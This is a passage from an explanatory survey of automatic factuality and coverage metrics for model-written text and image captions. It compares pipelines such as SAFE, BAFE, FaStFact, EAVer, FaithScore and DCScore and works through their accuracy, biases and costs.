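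The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed that the claim needed a comparison with experts, and called for more detail about the raters' qualifications, pay and working methods. The figures show only that SAFE beat one group of raters at about a twentieth of the cost, which is a useful result but a much weaker one than "superhuman" suggests.

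### Wikipedia first, then the web

Zhao and colleagues combine the two sources in a pipeline called BAFE. It first checks each proposition against a Wikipedia page, much as *FACTSCORE* does, and accepts those the page supports. A model then rewrites each remaining proposition to make sense on its own, sends Google a single query for it, and reads the titles and short extracts ("snippets") of the top five results. BAFE has no relevance filter.

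To compare the three pipelines, Zhao and colleagues used 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which contained 786 propositions. Three trained students with full internet access checked every proposition, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer. All three agreed on 685 propositions.

| Pipeline | Agreement with the students | Cost per response | Time per response |
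| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *FACTSCORE* | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

BAFE did better than SAFE with a fifth of the searches per proposition, or none at all if Wikipedia was enough. Zhao and colleagues think that extra searches often return the same snippets and can mislead the model. One proposition correctly credited the film *City of God* with four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA", and it rejected the proposition, apparently because it counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations. BAFE's single search also returned a Wikipedia snippet with the right number.

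The difference between BAFE and SAFE is about 38 propositions from only 18 biographies, so it could easily be larger or smaller on other texts. The comparison is also a little unfair to *FACTSCORE*, which is meant to measure only whether Wikipedia supports a proposition. The students could use any source, so some of their disagreements with *FACTSCORE* are not mistakes by its own definition.

BAFE checks a proposition against the web only if it fails the Wikipedia check. The second check can recover true propositions that the first one missed, but it also gives false propositions another chance to pass. For example, if the Wikipedia check wrongly accepted 10% of false propositions and the web check wrongly accepted 20% of the rest, BAFE would accept 28% of false propositions overall. This weakness may not show up in an agreement figure.

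### Skipping the search

Many propositions are so well known that searching for them seems wasteful. In FaStFact, a pipeline by Wan and colleagues, the model that extracts claims therefore also judges them from memory. It labels each claim as supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStFact accepts a label without a search only if it is one of the first three and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

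For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,050 words, instead of relying on snippets averaging about 24 words. A keyword search then picks out the parts of the pages most relevant to the claim, and a model gives the verdict.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that the global smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found snippets with growth figures for other periods and couldn't reach a verdict. FaStFact found a page with sales for every year, from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and correctly rejected the claim. (Growth averaged about 37% a year.)

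FaStFact used about 5,600 tokens per answer on Wan and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. Much of the reduction comes from skipping searches. When FaStFact checked answers by GPT-4o, its model judged about two thirds of the claims from memory, ranging from 53% in biographies to 85% in answers to LongFact questions.

FaStFact's accuracy is harder to judge because annotators built the benchmark by correcting its own lists of claims and verdicts, which favors it over pipelines that word or divide claims differently. When the labels were reduced to supported, non-supported and irrelevant, FaStFact's labels matched the annotators' on 92.9% of claims overall but only 87.5% in biographies. Its combined score for accuracy and number of claims in biographies was also 0.68, compared with 0.52 using the annotators' labels. Biographies contain many more false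 claims than the benchmark's other texts, so the risk of relying on a model's memory to check claims is greatest there.

### Deciding when to search

Language models that check claims from memory can accept many unsupported ones. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without search on two benchmarks and found that they wrongly accepted between 41% and 97% of the claims whose correct label was "unsupported". The best current models did better than small ones, but even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of these claims on one benchmark and 42% on the other.

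Zheng and colleagues' checker, EAVer, learns when to search. It lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for the whole group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims. To train it, they had Claude Opus 4.8 produce 1,447 examples of this process, with live searches and access to the correct labels. Smaller models then learned from the examples without seeing those labels.

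The table shows their results on the benchmark that Wan and colleagues built. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by accepting every claim. The number of searches is an average over both benchmarks.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
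| *FACTSCORE* | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

SAFE searched the most and wrongly accepted the most claims, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that more searching doesn't always help. More surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 from memory than the four older pipelines had with search. The benchmark may favour it, since some labels started out as verdicts a model gave from memory, which annotators then reviewed. The comparison also scores only claims whose wording is close enough to a claim in the benchmark. *FACTSCORE* had few such matches, so its result is less certain. Even the best checker in the table accepted more than a third of unsupported claims.

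### Contradicted or just unconfirmed

"Unsupported" covers both propositions that the source contradicts and propositions that it never mentions, such as the actor's donations to charity.

FaStFact distinguishes these cases by labeling each claim that reaches the search stage as supported, refuted, unverifiable, subject to conflicting evidence, or without enough evidence. It drops unverifiable claims and counts refuted claims and those with conflicting or insufficient evidence as non-supported. In the annotators' labels, the mix of verdicts depends heavily on the kind of text. Each figure below is a share of all claims.

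| Kind of text | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 24.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| General questions | 9.0% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| LongFact answers | 4.5% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Open-ended answers and essays | 1.7% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| Expert questions | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

In biographies, refuted claims outnumber claims without enough evidence by more than two to one. In essays and answers to expert questions, claims without enough evidence outnumber refuted ones by about four to one, probably because biographies contain more names and dates, which a source is likely to state outright. A low score for a biography is therefore better evidence of false claims than an equally low score for an essay.

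*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) found even more unconfirmed claims in answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each of 1,913 claims. They found support for 48.6%, contradicting evidence for 13.1%, and not enough information for 29.2%. The remaining 9.1% were opinions and other statements that nobody could check. Excluding these, factuality is 53% if unconfirmed claims count as failures, as in *FACTSCORE*, and 79% if they are left out too.

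The searches found an average of 9.4 candidate pages per claim, and only two claims had none, but the pages didn't settle the question. The researchers accepted only websites that an outside institution had vetted, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies, and they excluded PDF files. A wider search would presumably have settled more claims, but with less reliable evidence.

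Niwa and colleagues also attach a date to every verdict, because a claim about who runs a company can be true one year and false the next. They mark which claims directly answer the question, and only a quarter do. All six models they tested were less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones. This difference isn't visible in a score that weights every proposition equally, as *FACTSCORE* does.

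Language models don't reliably distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it unless they are explicitly prompted to. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles written by a language model, uses a strict rule, with worked examples, that the checker may call a claim refuted only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with it. If the evidence never mentions the subject, the checker must return "insufficient". According to the paper, a checker without this rule treats missing evidence as counter-evidence and labels too many claims false.

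*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) enforces a similar distinction after the model has answered. A program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has identified at least one passage that favors that verdict, with a confidence of at least 0.6. For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others refute it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". The program changes any verdict that breaks these rules to "not enough information". The drawback is that this confidence comes from the same model that gave the verdict.

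Results from different benchmarks aren't necessarily comparable, even when the benchmarks share a label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that many fact-checking benchmarks have a "not enough information" label but follow no common rule for what evidence to supply with the claims labelled that way. A checker that applies the label correctly when given an empty or unrelated page may still fail when the page discusses the right subject but leaves out the crucial detail.

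### How much depends on the source

Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of the source by using the same model to check the same biographies twice, first against web search results and then against the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The biographies came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five versions of it trained to be more factual using other researchers' methods.

The untrained model's average factuality was 35.1% when checked against the web and 14.0% when checked against Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia instead of the web lowered factuality by about 20 points for every version that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of the claims that Wikipedia did.

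The choice of evidence also changed the ranking. The versions trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. Only FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, and the other differences could be due to chance. A researcher who used only Wikipedia could therefore have reported that FactGRPO's training worked, even though web evidence showed no benefit.

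Min and colleagues had been less worried about Wikipedia's gaps. They searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for only three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page didn't mention. But with a sample this small, the true share with support could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. In Amatya and colleagues' data, the web supported roughly a quarter of the claims that Wikipedia didn't. Some of those claims may also have been on Wikipedia, because the researchers' search split the article into 25-word pieces, which can easily lack the context a checker needs.

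The web covers more, but it also repeats rumours and mistakes, and a page can support a false claim as clearly as a true one. The score measures agreement with whichever source a researcher chooses, so it means little unless the researcher also reports the source.

### Which way the errors push the score

A checker's mistakes affect the score in a predictable way. Let p be the share of propositions that the source really supports. Let a be the share of those that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported propositions that it wrongly accepts. Then:

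**measured factuality = a × p + b × (1 − p)**

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true propositions and 50% of false ones, which is about as lenient as several of the checkers in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. A text with a true factuality of 70% then scores 81.5%, and one with 60% scores 77%. The checker raises both scores and shrinks the difference between them from 10 points to 4.5. A strict checker, which rejects many true propositions along with most false ones, makes both scores too low and also shrinks the difference.

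Amatya and colleagues' audit suggests that VeriScore was too strict on their data. The two researchers who read the 300 extracted claims also judged, independently of each other, whether the evidence supported each claim. They saw up to ten web search results per claim but not VeriScore's verdict. They could answer that the evidence was inconclusive, which counted as unsupported.

The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. The evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims, so VeriScore's factuality scores are likely to be too low.

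Applying these rates to all claims would raise the untrained model's 35% for biographies to about 57%, and its 62% for general instructions to about 73%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from about 200 claims on which two people agreed, and such claims are probably easier than average. The audit also leaves out true claims for which the search found no good evidence, and counting those would raise the accuracy further.

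Zheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their test, VeriScore accepted half of all unsupported claims, whereas the audit's results imply that it accepts fewer than one in ten. The two tests used different texts, possibly different models to judge the claims, and different standards of correctness. In the audit, people checked claims against the same kind of search results that VeriScore uses, so a claim counted as supported if those results backed it, even if a fuller search would have refuted it. The annotators in the other test had longer extracts from web pages and could search for more evidence themselves.

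The bias can also vary between the systems being compared, even with the same checker and source. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, PerplexityAI scored 13.2 points higher than ChatGPT. The automatic version that used ChatGPT as the checker with retrieved passages measured a gap of 7.2 points, and the stricter version with LLaMA measured 2.9. Both ranked the two systems correctly, but the stricter version's score was almost exact for ChatGPT and nearly 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues recommend running both versions on any new model and reporting how well they agree.

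## How is a proposition checked against an image?

For a caption, the knowledge source is the picture, so the checker doesn't need to search for evidence. But a vision-language model used as the checker can misread the picture, just as the captioning model did. Researchers therefore often give the checker a human-written caption as well. Text is easier for a model to use, but no caption mentions everything in a picture, so the human-written caption may leave out a true proposition.

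Even a person looking at the picture can't settle every proposition. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), seven volunteers compared claims from machine-written captions with the images. Of 47 claims from captions by the model LLaVA-NeXT, they marked 21% as uncertain and only 4% as wrong. Factuality would be about 73% if uncertain claims counted as failures and 94% if they were left out. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that how unconfirmed claims are treated matters as much for images as for written sources.

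### Using only the image

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, check a model's answer about an image in three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. Only descriptive pieces, which report what is in the image, go on to the next step.
2. ChatGPT breaks these pieces into atomic facts about objects, counts, colours, relations and other attributes.
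3. A model that can see the image decides whether it supports each fact.

The score is the share of facts that pass. Like *FACTSCORE*, it does not measure omissions, and Jing and colleagues suggest reporting the average length of the answers alongside it.

ChatGPT's labels in the first step matched those of human annotators for 91% of the pieces. For the third step, the researchers compared seven checkers on 1,380 facts, and the best, LLaVA-1.5, judged about 85% of them correctly. The facts came from answers by two models that scored 81% and 84% for factuality on a similar set of questions, by FaithScore's own measure. A checker that accepted every fact might therefore be right about 80% of the time, which makes the 85% less impressive.

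FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best older metric. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, depending on the share of facts the annotators had rejected.

LLaVA-1.5 was also one of the six models the researchers evaluated, and it ranked first on long answers. That ranking may be right, but a model that mistakes a vase for a jug when writing a caption could easily make the same mistake when checking it. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) raises this as a general objection to checkers that have only the image. It considers such shared errors especially dangerous in descriptions for blind people, who can't check the picture themselves.

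### Adding a human caption

Lee and colleagues use GPT-4o to split a caption into atomic propositions and judge each one using both the image and a human-written reference caption. The score is the share of propositions that GPT-4o judges true. They compare this metric with FaithScore, which uses only the image, and with a version of *FACTSCORE* that uses only the reference caption.

Suppose the reference for the earlier picture of a dog on a rug doesn't mention the dog's red collar. A checker with only the reference will reject the true proposition "The dog has a red collar", while one with only the image will accept it if it can make out the collar. The reference is more useful for details that are hard to see, such as whether the bowl is empty.

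### Planted errors and real ones

Lee and colleagues tested the metric on the same altered captions that exposed the weakness of BLEU and ROUGE. The original captions came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions. Given each image, GPT-4o wrote three altered versions of its caption. One added an object, one changed the spatial relations, and one changed about three words describing attributes. The reference captions came from a separate set by other writers.

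The table compares their metric with four others. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text, to measure how closely a caption matches an image, and RefCLIPScore also uses the reference. CLAIR uses GPT-4o to produce one overall score, and ALOHa compares the objects in the caption with those in the reference.

| Metric | Correct caption | Added object | Wrong attributes | Wrong relations |
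| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues' factuality | 62.8 | 52.3 | 60.9 | 51.9 |
| CLAIR | 86.9 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| ALOHa | 36.2 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| CLIPScore | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| RefCLIPScore | 75.5 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

The two CLIP-based scores barely changed, and both were slightly higher for captions with wrong relations than for correct ones. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption and mostly ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the cat is under the feather" from "the feather is under the cat". ALOHa misses wrong relations because it checks only objects.

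Lee and colleagues' metric ranked the correct captions first, but wrong attributes barely lowered its score. A caption of this length probably has around 20 propositions. If three of them became false and GPT-4o detected all three, the score should fall by roughly 10 points, but it fell by 1.9. CLAIR also ranked the correct captions first, and its score fell by 6.9, though its scale isn't directly comparable.

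The low score for correct captions is a bigger problem. GPT-4o rejected about 37% of the propositions in human captions, even with a reference caption to help. If those captions contain no errors, a caption that scores 63% may be entirely correct.

The error also varies between captions. In the comparison of eight models mentioned earlier, GPT-4V's captions scored 78.6, well above the correct human captions. GPT-4V can't have been more accurate than captions without errors, so the checker must have accepted a larger share of its true propositions. This is probably because human writers mention small details that GPT-4o can't detect, whereas models tend to describe what another model can easily detect. The two experiments may have used different images, which could explain part of the gap. But it still seems risky to use this score to compare human captions with model captions, or a cautious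 model with one that describes fine detail.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. GPT-4o made the changes and judged the results, so the test contains only errors that GPT-4o could recognise. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared planted errors with real ones. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, film stills, posters and screenshots, in captions averaging about 200 words. Professional annotators corrected the captions, and every word they changed counted as a real error.

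Gemini 3 Flash created the planted errors by altering facts in the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then tried to spot the changes without seeing the image, and the researchers removed the ones it found so that finding the rest would require looking at the image. They then asked models to mark the wrong words in both sets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.66 on planted errors and 0.12 on real ones. The largest Qwen3.5 model got 0.61 and 0.13, and GPT-5.4 got 0.45 and 0.07. Real errors are presumably harder to detect because a strong model made them with the image as input, so they are concentrated in details that models tend to misread. Models from other companies did little or no better than Gemini on real errors, which suggests that using a different model as the checker doesn't eliminate shared failures.

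These figures don't apply directly to checkers like Lee and colleagues'. The models had no reference caption and had to find the exact wrong words in a whole caption, which is much harder than judging one proposition at a time. Even so, a metric that passes a planted-error test may miss most of the errors that good captioning models make.

### Agreement with people, and the effect of style

In a second test, Lee and colleagues used captions that two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, generated for 100 DOCCI images. For each image, people judged which caption was more factual. The researchers dropped pairs whose captions were similarly factual and measured how well each metric's choices correlated with the human choices on the remaining pairs. They then added human-written captions in a different style from DOCCI's and repeated the comparison for two of the metrics.

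| Metric | Evidence | Two models' captions | With human captions added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithScore | Image | 62.5 | not reported |
| *FACTSCORE* | Reference caption | 67.9 | 18.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Both | 70.2 | 61.4 |

The figures are Spearman rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect agreement. The differences in the third column are too small to mean much. If both the people and the metrics chose each model about half the time, these correlations would correspond to agreement on roughly 81%, 84% and 85% of the pairs. With fewer than 100 pairs, the gap between the reference-only metric and the combined one would be about one pair. Dropping the near-ties also made the task easier for every metric.

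The fall from 67.9 to 18.3 is too large to dismiss in this way. The reference-only metric gave the human captions low scores, although they were clearly more factual than the models' captions. Lee and colleagues call this a stylistic bias, because the metric gives higher scores to captions that resemble the reference in style, tone or phrasing. Differences in content may matter just as much, because two people describing the same photograph will pick out different details, and the metric counts a true detail as an error if the reference omits it.

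An image-only checker shouldn't have this bias, since it doesn't use the reference, but the test with human captions doesn't include FaithScore. The results therefore show that checking against both the image and the reference works much better than checking against the reference alone, but they provide much less evidence on whether it works better than checking against the image alone.

A more exhaustive reference makes the bias less of a problem. Ananthram and colleagues used descriptions of artworks that experts at the U.S. National Gallery of Art wrote for people who can't see them. These average 251 words and contain about two and a half times as many objects, attributes and relations as DOCCI captions. Their metric, PoSh, compares a new description with the reference without using the image. It breaks both texts into objects, attributes and relations, and a language model checks whether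 each item appears in the other text. Items in the new description that are missing from the reference count as mistakes, and items in the reference that are missing from the new description count as omissions.

With such references, PoSh's mistake scores correlated at 0.52 with the judgements of art history students, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5 when it compared the same texts directly. If an expert has described nearly everything in a painting, a detail the expert doesn't mention is more likely to be wrong.

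In CAPEval, Liu and colleagues also withhold the image from the judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is a language model without vision, and it uses a checklist that people have verified. This prevents the judge from misreading the image, but someone has to write and check a long list for every image.

### Asking about one thing at a time

Lee and colleagues based their approach on an experiment with invented objects. They had LLaVA-NeXT write long captions, used GPT-4 to list the objects, and asked annotators to mark those that weren't in the picture. They then tried four ways of giving each object a suspicion score:

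- **Confidence** uses the probability p that LLaVA-NeXT gave to the object's name while writing the caption. The score is −log p, so an unlikely word is more suspicious.
- **Consistency** has the model write 40 captions of the same image with some randomness. If t of them mention the object, the score is −log(t ÷ 40).
- **Object detector** uses a separate program that finds objects in images.
- **Isolation** shows LLaVA-NeXT the image without the caption and asks whether the object is in the photo. The score is −log of the probability of "Yes".

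They compared the methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The last column shows the share of real objects that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the invented ones.

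| Method | AUROC | Real objects wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 57.5% | 95.1% |
| Object detector | 61.5% | 95.7% |
| Consistency | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| Isolation | 81.4% | 71.7% |

Confidence and consistency could not detect invented objects after about the 192nd token. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on its own text and less on the image as a caption gets longer. After describing a kitchen for 150 words, it may confidently add a kettle in most of its 40 attempts because kitchens usually have one. Asking about the kettle separately removes the text that made it seem likely. CapMAS, their system for correcting captions, is based on the same reasoning.

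The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the breakdown by position covers only confidence and consistency and doesn't directly show that isolation catches objects invented late in a caption. But isolation found many of the errors using the same model that wrote the captions. Some errors must therefore come from the surrounding text rather than from misreading the image, and a model can catch those in its own captions. Isolation is still far from reliable, since catching 95% of the invented objects would mean wrongly flagging nearly three quarters of the real ones.

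Newer models also benefit from judging claims separately. *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) had three models score the same image-text pairs both all at once and by splitting the text into claims, checking each claim and combining the results. Splitting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average over eight benchmarks from 74.0 to 77.6, and raised the averages of two small Qwen3.5 models by about 5 points. Many of these benchmarks use short texts, so long captions can't be the only reason splitting helps.

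Splitting a text into propositions doesn't always improve accuracy. On a counting benchmark, it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 87.6% to 85.1%. The whole evaluation also cost about $650 with splitting, compared with $150 for scoring whole texts.

### Using the reference only for coverage

DCScore, from Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, also uses an image and a human caption, but for different purposes. A language model splits the caption into a set of propositions P, and people split the reference into a set O. A model then finds Q, the propositions in P that the reference mentions or implies. Separately, GPT-4o looks at the image and answers yes or no for every proposition in P. The image alone therefore decides what is true, which should protect the factuality score from the reference's style. Precision is the share of true propositions, as before, but recall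 has an unusual formula:

**recall = (matched + extra) ÷ (reference propositions + extra)**

"Matched" is the size of Q, and "extra" is the number of true propositions that aren't in the reference. Suppose a reference and a caption each have 20 propositions, and 14 of the caption's are true. Ten of those match the reference and four are extra. Precision is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70, and recall is (10 + 4) ÷ (20 + 4), or 0.58.

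Ye and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, calculate it once for all propositions and once for only the descriptive ones, and average the two. They had annotators rate 500 captions, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with DCScore, 0.42 with the next best metric and 0.19 with FaithScore. FaithScore did much better in its own paper, where the ratings covered only false statements. If the annotators for DCScore also marked captions down for missing details, a metric that ignores omissions would naturally do worse.

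DCScore's correlation with the ratings depended somewhat on the quality of the reference. It was 0.55 with short references like those in older caption datasets, and 0.65 with detailed references written by GPT-4o, nearly as high as with human ones.

Ananthram and colleagues independently tested DCScore on their set of artworks, for which students had compared pairs of descriptions for mistakes and omissions. DCScore predicted the judgements about mistakes better than any other metric, with a correlation of 0.54. For omissions, its correlation was only 0.40, compared with 0.58 for PoSh. They attribute the weaker result to GPT-4o not covering all the detail in the references.

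The recall formula may contribute too, because extra details can make up for missing ones. A caption that contains only 10 of the 20 items in a reference has a recall of 0.50. Adding 20 true details that the reference doesn't mention raises its recall to 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, although ten reference items are still missing. The result therefore no longer measures how much of the reference the caption covers, though rewarding true details makes sense if the reference is incomplete.

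DCScore is also slow and expensive. It took about 25 seconds per description in this test, while PoSh took two. Ananthram and colleagues left it out of a second, larger test because they expected that running it would cost $1,000.

### Showing the checker where to look

Roy and colleagues try to improve image-only checking by pointing the model to the right part of the picture. For each claim in a caption, a detection program draws boxes around the relevant regions. Their checker, VisExMEM, then sees the boxes together with the whole image and assigns log-probabilities to the answers "yes" and "no". If these are s(yes) and s(no), the support for the claim is:

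**q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(yes) − s(no)))**

Equal log-probabilities give a support of 0.5, and a difference of 2 in favour of "yes" gives 0.88. The caption's score is the average of q over all claims. Unlike the other factuality scores, it doesn't count accepted claims, so a caption whose claims all have support near 0.5 can score about the same as one where half the claims have support near 1 and half near 0.

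Two parts of the training are meant to keep the checker from guessing. It learns from pairs of claims about the same image that differ in a single detail, such as "two dogs" and "three dogs." It is also rewarded for relying on the right evidence. Hiding the marked region should lower its support for a true claim more than hiding a random region of the same kind.

Roy and colleagues built AGITA-Bench to compare checkers claim by claim. It contains 600 image-text pairs and 8,735 claims. Half of the texts are captions of real photographs, and the other half are prompts from which a model generated the paired images. People rated how well the image supported each claim, from 0 to 4. The table shows the correlation between these ratings and the checkers' scores for individual claims, again multiplied by 100.

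| Checker | Correlation for individual claims |
| --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without special training | 36.5 |
| VisExMEM-9B | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.7 |

VisExMEM is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, so the boxes and training together brought a clear improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without either, which suggests that the model's general ability matters more than the checker's design. CLIPScore's result is essentially zero, so a metric that compares a whole caption with an image is almost useless for judging single claims.

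No checker should be expected to reach 100, because people don't fully agree on the ratings. Seven annotators rated the same 30 pairs, and their average agreement on claims was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one person rated each of the other 570 pairs, so some of a checker's apparent errors are probably disagreements with that person. Most claims also got high ratings (3.35 out of 4 on average), which makes a high correlation harder to achieve.

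## How do questions measure coverage?

A checker can judge only what a text states, so finding missing information requires a different test. One method is to write questions about the subject and give them to a reader, usually a language model, that sees only the text. If the text contains the information, the reader should be able to answer. Coverage is usually the share of questions the reader answers correctly.

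### Questions about summaries

The method comes from research on summarisation. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, scored a news summary by how well a program could use it to answer human-written questions about the central people and things in the article. They also trained a summariser to maximise this score.

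Later metrics write the questions automatically. QAEval, from *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020), starts from a human-written reference summary. Suppose the reference contains the sentence "The council approved the bridge in March". A program picks "in March" as an answer, and a model writes a matching question, "When did the council approve the bridge?" A second model tries to answer it from the new summary, and a program compares the two answers. If the new summary says "early last spring", the answer may be correct but shares no words with "in March". Answering the questions and verifying the answers are QAEval's two bottlenecks, according to the paper.

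*QuestEval* (2021) does without a reference summary by generating questions from the source document. A long document yields many trivial questions, so a separate component gives each question a weight for its importance. As *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains, the score also uses the probability that the summary can answer each question. In simplified form:

**recall = Σ (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) ÷ Σ weight**

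Suppose a document yields two important questions with a weight of 1 each and two minor ones with a weight of 0.1 each. A summary that answers only the important questions has a recall of 2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.91, instead of the 0.50 it would get with equal weights.

QuestEval also works in the other direction, generating questions from the summary and answering them from the source. This tests whether the summary is accurate, much as FEQA does. According to *QuestEval*, earlier question-based metrics had not outperformed ROUGE, but combining both directions gave much better agreement with human judgements.

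### Fifty questions about one picture

For captions, Lee and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of comparing differently worded answers. They built their question set from IIW-400, a collection of 400 images with very detailed human descriptions:

1. GPT-4o wrote more than 50 questions for each image.
2. Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, helped find near-duplicates, which the researchers removed.
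3. People rewrote or deleted questions that were ambiguous, flawed or answerable from common knowledge.
4. People marked the correct answers.

This left 19,899 questions, or 49.8 per image, each with up to four options. To score a captioning model, GPT-4o answers the questions from the model's captions without seeing the images.

One of the images shows a room with a television and Christmas decorations. Suppose a model gives it the caption "A living room decorated for Christmas. A large painting is in the centre, and there is a table in the foreground." The table applies five of the real questions to this made-up caption.

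| Question | Correct option | What the caption offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where was the photo likely taken? | Inside a house | The answer |
| What is the main focus of the photo? | A television and decorations | Half the answer, but no other option mentions decorations |
| What is in the center of the photo? | A television | A wrong answer, because "a painting" is one of the options |
| What type of ornaments are on the triangular decoration on the table? | Christmas baubles | Nothing, but "Christmas" makes the right option easy to guess |
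| What is the texture of the table in the foreground? | One of four textures | Nothing |

The caption fully answers only one of the five questions, but a reader willing to guess would probably get three right, and four with some luck. The questions also give away information, such as the triangular decoration in the fourth question, which the caption never mentions. The caption also loses a point for its false claim about a painting, so this kind of coverage score partly measures accuracy, and one mistake can lower both factuality and coverage.

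On this test, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 30%, far below GPT-4V's 52.6%. A single caption may not contain everything a model can say about an image. When Lee and colleagues merged each model's captions from five different prompts, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's coverage rose from 42.2% to 47.9%, while GPT-4V's barely changed. Scores have risen since then. In *ReflectCAP* (2026), which uses the same metric, GPT-4.1-mini reached 69.3% with captions it had corrected itself.

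### When the caption doesn't contain the answer

Idefics2-8B's coverage of 13.4% looks impossible at first, because guessing among four options should give 25%. If a caption supplies the answers to a share c of the questions, and the reader guesses at random among K options on the rest, then:

**accuracy = c + (1 − c) ÷ K**

With K = 4, an accuracy of 13.4% would require c to be about −15%. Random variation can't explain a score this low over almost 20,000 questions. Captions with many false statements could push the score below chance, but Idefics2's captions had the highest factuality of the eight models.

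The likely explanation is that GPT-4o declined to answer many questions and got no credit for them. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues don't state a rule for questions the caption can't answer, but it fits *ReflectCAP*, which describes the score as the ratio of correctly answered questions. The scores may still include some lucky guesses, since it isn't clear how often GPT-4o guessed when it could have declined.

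Later benchmarks state how they treat questions that a caption cannot answer. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to every question except yes/no questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1 ÷ K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. VCapsBench, a benchmark for video captions, uses questions that a reader answers with "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". *RefCaptioner* (2026), which uses VCapsBench on 5,666 videos, gives the benchmark's coverage as 1 minus the share of unanswerable questions. Huang and colleagues use coverage in the same selective sense in CapProbe.

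These rules can give the same caption quite different scores. Suppose a caption leads to 20 correct answers and 5 wrong ones on 50 four-option questions, and lacks the information needed to answer the other 25.

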